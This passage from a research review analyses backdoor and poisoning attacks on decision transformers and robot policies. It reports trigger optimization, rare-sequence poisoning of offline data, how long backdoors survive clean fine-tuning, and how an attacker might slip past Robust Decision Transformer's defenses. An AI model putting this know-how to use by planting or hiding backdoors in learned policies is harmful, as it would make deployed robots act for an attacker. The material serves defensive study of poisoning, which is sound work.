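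The attack is harder than the 1% figure suggests. The attacker, like TrojanTO's, controls the fine-tuning and can train separately on the clean and poisoned examples. The attacker also optimizes the object's texture, size and position. This made the biggest difference, raising the completion rate from 20.4% to 86.4% in one set of tasks, which fits TrojanTO's finding that optimizing the trigger matters. The object also stays in the scene, so the model doesn't need to retain information about it from earlier timesteps.

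Huang and colleagues divided the attacker's task into five stages: approaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it and leaving it stably on the plate. The robot nearly always approached the object under all three attacks they compared, but the two earlier attacks often failed at later stages. In tests on one model, GoBA's success rate fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting and releasing, and BackdoorVLA-VT's fell by 45 points between releasing and stable placement. They completed the full task in 7.6% and 14.8% of episodes, respectively. With the new attack, the robot released the object in 90.2% of episodes and placed it stably in 86.4%.

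Disrupting a robot is therefore much easier than controlling it. In another set of tasks, GoBA made the robot fail its instructed task 94.2% of the time but complete the attacker's task only 35.6% of the time. The difference also appeared on a real robot arm, where the new attack stopped the instructed task in 72 of 80 trials and completed the attacker's task in 46. TrojanTO demonstrates disruption with its repeated triggers and some control with its persistent backdoor. That control covers only a fixed action, whereas a robot picking up a cup has to choose a different action at each step and adjust to where the cup is.

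These backdoors were also hard to remove. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean demonstrations, the robot still completed the attacker's task in 73.4% of episodes, down from 86.4%. TrojanTO's success rate on HalfCheetah, by contrast, fell to about 4% after 10,000 steps. The models and scores are too different to compare directly, but both attackers added their backdoors by fine-tuning, and the robot result shows that a backdoor added this late isn't necessarily easy to remove.

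### Experiments still missing for decision transformers

The simplest experiment still missing is to repeat the persistent backdoor attack with context windows of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. If the effect always ends when the trigger leaves the window, the trigger itself is responsible. If the effect continues after that, researchers could replace the past actions in the window with normal ones and check whether the policy recovers.

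For sequence triggers, the best control would be the same readings in a different order. A policy that has learned the sequence should respond only to the correct order. It would also help to train BC on the same poisoned data, once with only the current state and once with the full window. The current-state version should fail if the final reading looks ordinary. If the full-window version did as well as the DT, the return-to-go would probably not matter much.

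Kitchen would suit tests of control over a whole trajectory because its recordings already show a robot arm doing several jobs, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. An attacker could add a trigger to some recordings of one job and test whether the DT switches to that job when the trigger appears. Researchers could then score each stage separately, as Huang and colleagues did, to see whether the arm finishes the attacker's job or only abandons its own.

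## Evidence from corrupted data without triggers

Few experiments plant the same backdoor in a decision transformer (DT) and a value-based learner. Two studies compare how well the two types of learner perform when trained on data that contains errors but no trigger. On small datasets, a plain DT beat the value-based learners by a wide margin on average. On full datasets, the plain DT performed best with corrupted states, but a value-based learner designed for corrupted data did better when the errors were in the actions or rewards. These results are only indirect evidence about backdoors, because training tends to average out random errors, but a good predictor should learn a backdoor's consistent pattern.

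### Learning from damaged recordings

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, altered 30% of the steps in each dataset before training. They corrupted the states, the actions or the rewards, in two ways:

- **Random corruption** added noise of up to one standard deviation to each component of a state or action. It replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, although a Hopper robot normally earns about 3 per step.
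- **Adversarial corruption** used a value network trained on clean data to find the state or action changes, within the same limits, that most reduced the estimated value. It also reversed the sign of rewards.

The experiments also used less data, with 10% of the trajectories for three locomotion tasks and 1% for three robot-hand tasks, which left 50 trajectories for each hand task. The three Kitchen datasets were already small, so they were used in full. The table gives average scores over the nine tasks, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is expert level. RIQL is a version of IQL designed to withstand corrupted data.

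| Corruption | BC | CQL | RIQL | DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, states | 27.2 | 2.8 | 25.4 | 46.0 |
| Random, actions | 26.6 | 4.7 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| Random, rewards | 38.9 | 3.8 | 34.7 | 50.9 |
| Adversarial, states | 31.2 | 2.1 | 32.0 | 48.4 |
| Adversarial, actions | 6.3 | 2.7 | 19.2 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial, rewards | 38.9 | 4.3 | 39.2 | 54.7 |

The DT has the highest score in every row, but these scores also depend on how well each method learns from little data. CQL scored about zero on all three robot-hand tasks whatever the corruption, so it probably couldn't learn them from 50 recordings. The published tables give no scores for clean data, but BC ignores rewards, so its score with corrupted rewards, 38.9, is also its clean score. Random errors in the actions therefore lowered BC's score by about 32%, and adversarial errors lowered it by 84%.

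Corrupted states especially harm value-based learners. Each of their training examples contains a state and the next state, so one corrupted state spoils two examples. With 30% of states corrupted, 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the examples contain at least one. A DT with a 20-step window receives about six corrupted states, but it can still use the other 14 and its past actions to infer what the robot was doing.

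Xu and colleagues found that a longer history helped on Kitchen, while the return-to-go (RTG) mattered more on the locomotion tasks. More transformer layers helped on both. Using a transformer as RIQL's policy also improved its results, so some of the DT's advantage may come from the transformer rather than from avoiding value estimates.

### Why an earlier study ranked the DT lower

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced RIQL. In its experiments on the three full locomotion datasets, the DT averaged 46.0 under random corruption and 42.7 under adversarial corruption. It outperformed BC (23.7 and 20.5) but trailed RIQL (60.0 and 56.2).

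That comparison is between a plain DT and RIQL, a value-based learner with three protective changes. RIQL puts all state readings on the same scale, limits the influence of extreme errors on its value estimates, and trains several value estimates so that it can use a low one where they disagree. The DT beat both plain IQL, which averaged 43.6 and 33.1, and plain CQL, which averaged 35.5 and 26.6.

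Xu and colleagues also tested the full locomotion datasets with the same rate and size of random corruption, so the two studies can be compared directly.

| Corrupted element | DT, Yang | DT, Xu | RIQL, Yang | RIQL, Xu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 51.1 | 42.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 |
| Actions | 20.7 | 52.4 | 72.7 | 57.8 |
| Rewards | 60.9 | 52.3 | 70.5 | 60.4 |
| Average | 44.2 | 48.9 | 60.9 | 47.0 |

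Dataset size explains why the DT looks so strong in the later study's main results, but not why the two studies disagree on the full data. Xu's DT and RIQL scored almost the same on the full dataset, but with only 10% of it, the DT fell to 21.2 and RIQL fell further, to 13.7.

The type of corruption explains some of the difference for states. Yang and colleagues corrupted states and next states separately, so each kind of error affected 30% of RIQL's training examples, compared with 51% in the later study. The two studies used the same design for actions and rewards.

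RIQL's lower scores there probably come from shorter training. Yang's group trained it for 3,000 epochs, while Xu's group trained it for 1,000 and acknowledges that it may need longer on the full datasets.

None of this explains the DT's scores with corrupted actions. On HalfCheetah, it scored 36.3 in the earlier study and 35.1 in the later one, but its scores rose from 15.5 to 63.2 on Hopper and from 10.3 to 59.0 on Walker2d. In the earlier study, it did worse than BC on both Hopper and Walker2d, even though random action errors barely affected BC. Different DT settings or a mistake seem more likely explanations than a real weakness of sequence policies. If the DT had averaged 52.4 with corrupted actions in the earlier study, as it did in the later one, RIQL's lead under random corruption would have been about 6 points instead of 14.

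The earlier study also tested four larger mazes, where the DT scored zero under every type of corruption and RIQL averaged 34.5. BC also scored zero, and the study gives no scores for training on clean data, so the DT may be unable to solve these mazes even without corruption.

In both studies, with full locomotion datasets and random errors, the DT handled corrupted states better than RIQL, but RIQL handled corrupted actions and rewards better. Corrupted actions are probably the most relevant to backdoors, since poisoning a DT mainly means changing its action labels.

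### Poisoning rare sequences

An attacker can also choose which steps to damage. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) altered short sequences of behavior that rarely appear in the data to look like common ones. The attack has no trigger and is meant to make the policy always perform badly.

The attacker first sorts all state-action pairs into a few groups, eight on Walker2d, and labels each step with its group. The attacker then takes every five-step sequence and removes consecutive repeats, so "straight, straight, turn, turn, straight" becomes "straight, turn, straight". Next, the attacker counts these patterns and picks the sequences with the rarest ones, up to 1% of the data. The attacker changes the states and actions in those sequences by up to 5%, choosing the changes that produce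 the most common pattern.

The reasoning behind the attack is that the upper limit on the error in value estimates grows with the ratio between how often a sequence of steps would occur under the learned policy and how often it occurs in the data. If the largest such ratio for a single action in a state is C, the ratio for a sequence of l steps can be as large as C to the power l. If C is 2, a five-step sequence could be up to 32 times as common under the policy as in the data.

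Altering 1% of the data reduced the returns of CQL, BEAR, BCQ and BC by 83% on average. BC and CQL both lost about 82%. Since BC doesn't estimate values, errors in value estimates can't fully explain the losses. The study also ran an extra test on AWAC, but it didn't test any sequence policies.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that an algorithm is more vulnerable the more it relies on sequences. Their evidence is that CQL lost 91% of its return on Walker2d when it calculated values over five steps at a time, compared with 86% for the usual single step. This comparison covers one task, apparently with one random seed. Five-step CQL also uses the extra steps to estimate values, whereas a DT uses its history to choose an action. The sequences themselves may not matter much either, because altering five consecutive steps reduced CQL's return by 85% and altering scattered ones reduced it by 83%.

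The damage is surprisingly large. On Hopper, BC's score fell from 3,450 to 384, although 99% of its data was unchanged and the altered actions moved by at most 5%. In the RIQL study, BC's score on Hopper did not drop when random errors of up to one standard deviation affected 30% of its states or actions. Rare sequences could be unusually important, for example if they show the robot recovering from a stumble, but such a large effect needs replication. A replication could easily include a DT, because the attack leaves the trajectories in order.

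### Random errors and consistent patterns

Suppose the toy robot's correct torque in some state is −0.5, and torques in the dataset have a standard deviation of 0.5. Random corruption adds an error between −0.5 and 0.5 to 30% of the labels. These errors average zero, so the best prediction is still about −0.5. More data makes the corruption less harmful, because the typical error in the average falls from 0.05 with 10 similar examples to 0.005 with 1,000.

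If an attacker instead changes the same 30% of labels to 1, the errors are all in the same direction, so more data doesn't cancel them out. If a trigger marks the altered examples, more data and a better network help the attacker by making the separate response to the trigger easier to learn. A DT that learns well from noisy recordings could therefore also learn a backdoor well.

Adversarial action corruption falls between the two because it has no trigger but pushes actions towards low value instead of in random directions. In the small-data experiments, the DT's score was 38.5 under random action errors and 22.1 under adversarial ones, a drop of 43%. RIQL's score fell by 31% and BC's by 76%. The two policies that copy actions most directly therefore lost the most, which is consistent with the averaging argument, though CQL's scores were too low for a useful comparison.

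The corruption studies are also a poor test for backdoors because they measure return when no trigger is present, when a policy with a well-disguised backdoor would still do well. Tang and colleagues make a related point about RIQL, which its developers trained on corrupted data but tested without any attack.

Xu and colleagues also added errors to the observations at deployment, and the plain DT's performance fell considerably as those errors grew. But the policies had never learned to connect the corrupted observations with a particular action, so this isn't a backdoor test either. The *BAFFLE* experiments showed that noise doesn't necessarily disable a planted trigger.

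### Would Robust Decision Transformer stop a backdoor?

The same researchers built the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), which adds three protections to the ordinary DT. The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer is an unrelated method that changes the return labels to prepare for strong opponents.

During training, embedding dropout zeroes a random 10% to 20% of the components in the vectors that represent each RTG, state and action, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one component. This worked better than deleting raw sensor readings or whole states, which threw away too much information.

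Gaussian-weighted learning gives less weight to labels that the network predicts badly. If δ is the current prediction error, the weight is

w = exp(−β δ²)

where β controls how sharply the weight falls. With β = 1, an error of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.99 and an error of 1.5 gives 0.11. RDT also learns to predict rewards, and weights those errors in the same way.

Iterative data correction starts halfway through training. When the error for a recorded action is far above the average, RDT permanently replaces that action in the dataset with its own prediction. It can also correct rewards and then recalculate the RTGs. By the time correction starts, about 80% to 90% of the actions it flags are corrupted.

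Together these changes raised the average score from 45.1 to 57.8 under random corruption and from 41.7 to 54.3 under adversarial corruption. The score improved most for adversarial action errors, from 22.1 to 45.3.

RDT might also weaken a backdoor. If the network predicts −0.5 for a poisoned step whose label is 1, the error is 1.5 and the step gets only about a tenth of its normal weight. On Kitchen, where β was 30, the weight would be almost zero. If the network hasn't learned the trigger when correction begins, RDT could treat the target action as an error and replace it with a normal one, removing the poison from the dataset.

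If the network has already learned the trigger, it predicts the target action, so the error is small and RDT doesn't correct the poisoned label. An attacker could also choose a target closer to normal behavior, since a difference of 0.3 still gives a weight of 0.91 when β is 1. Embedding dropout probably wouldn't help much, because a trigger spread across many components would survive the loss of a few.

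A defender would also need to know what to correct. The RDT experiments corrected actions only when the researchers had corrupted actions, and rewards only when they had corrupted rewards. None of these protections would stop an attacker who edits the finished model, because that attacker can train it with an ordinary loss.

The RDT paper contains no backdoor test, and Dai and colleagues didn't attack RDT. A search of arXiv found no backdoor test of RDT, though the search could have missed one. The obvious experiment is to train a DT and an RDT on the same poisoned dataset, then compare how often the trigger works and count how many poisoned labels RDT replaces. Varying β and when correction starts would show whether RDT can remove the poison before it learns the backdoor.
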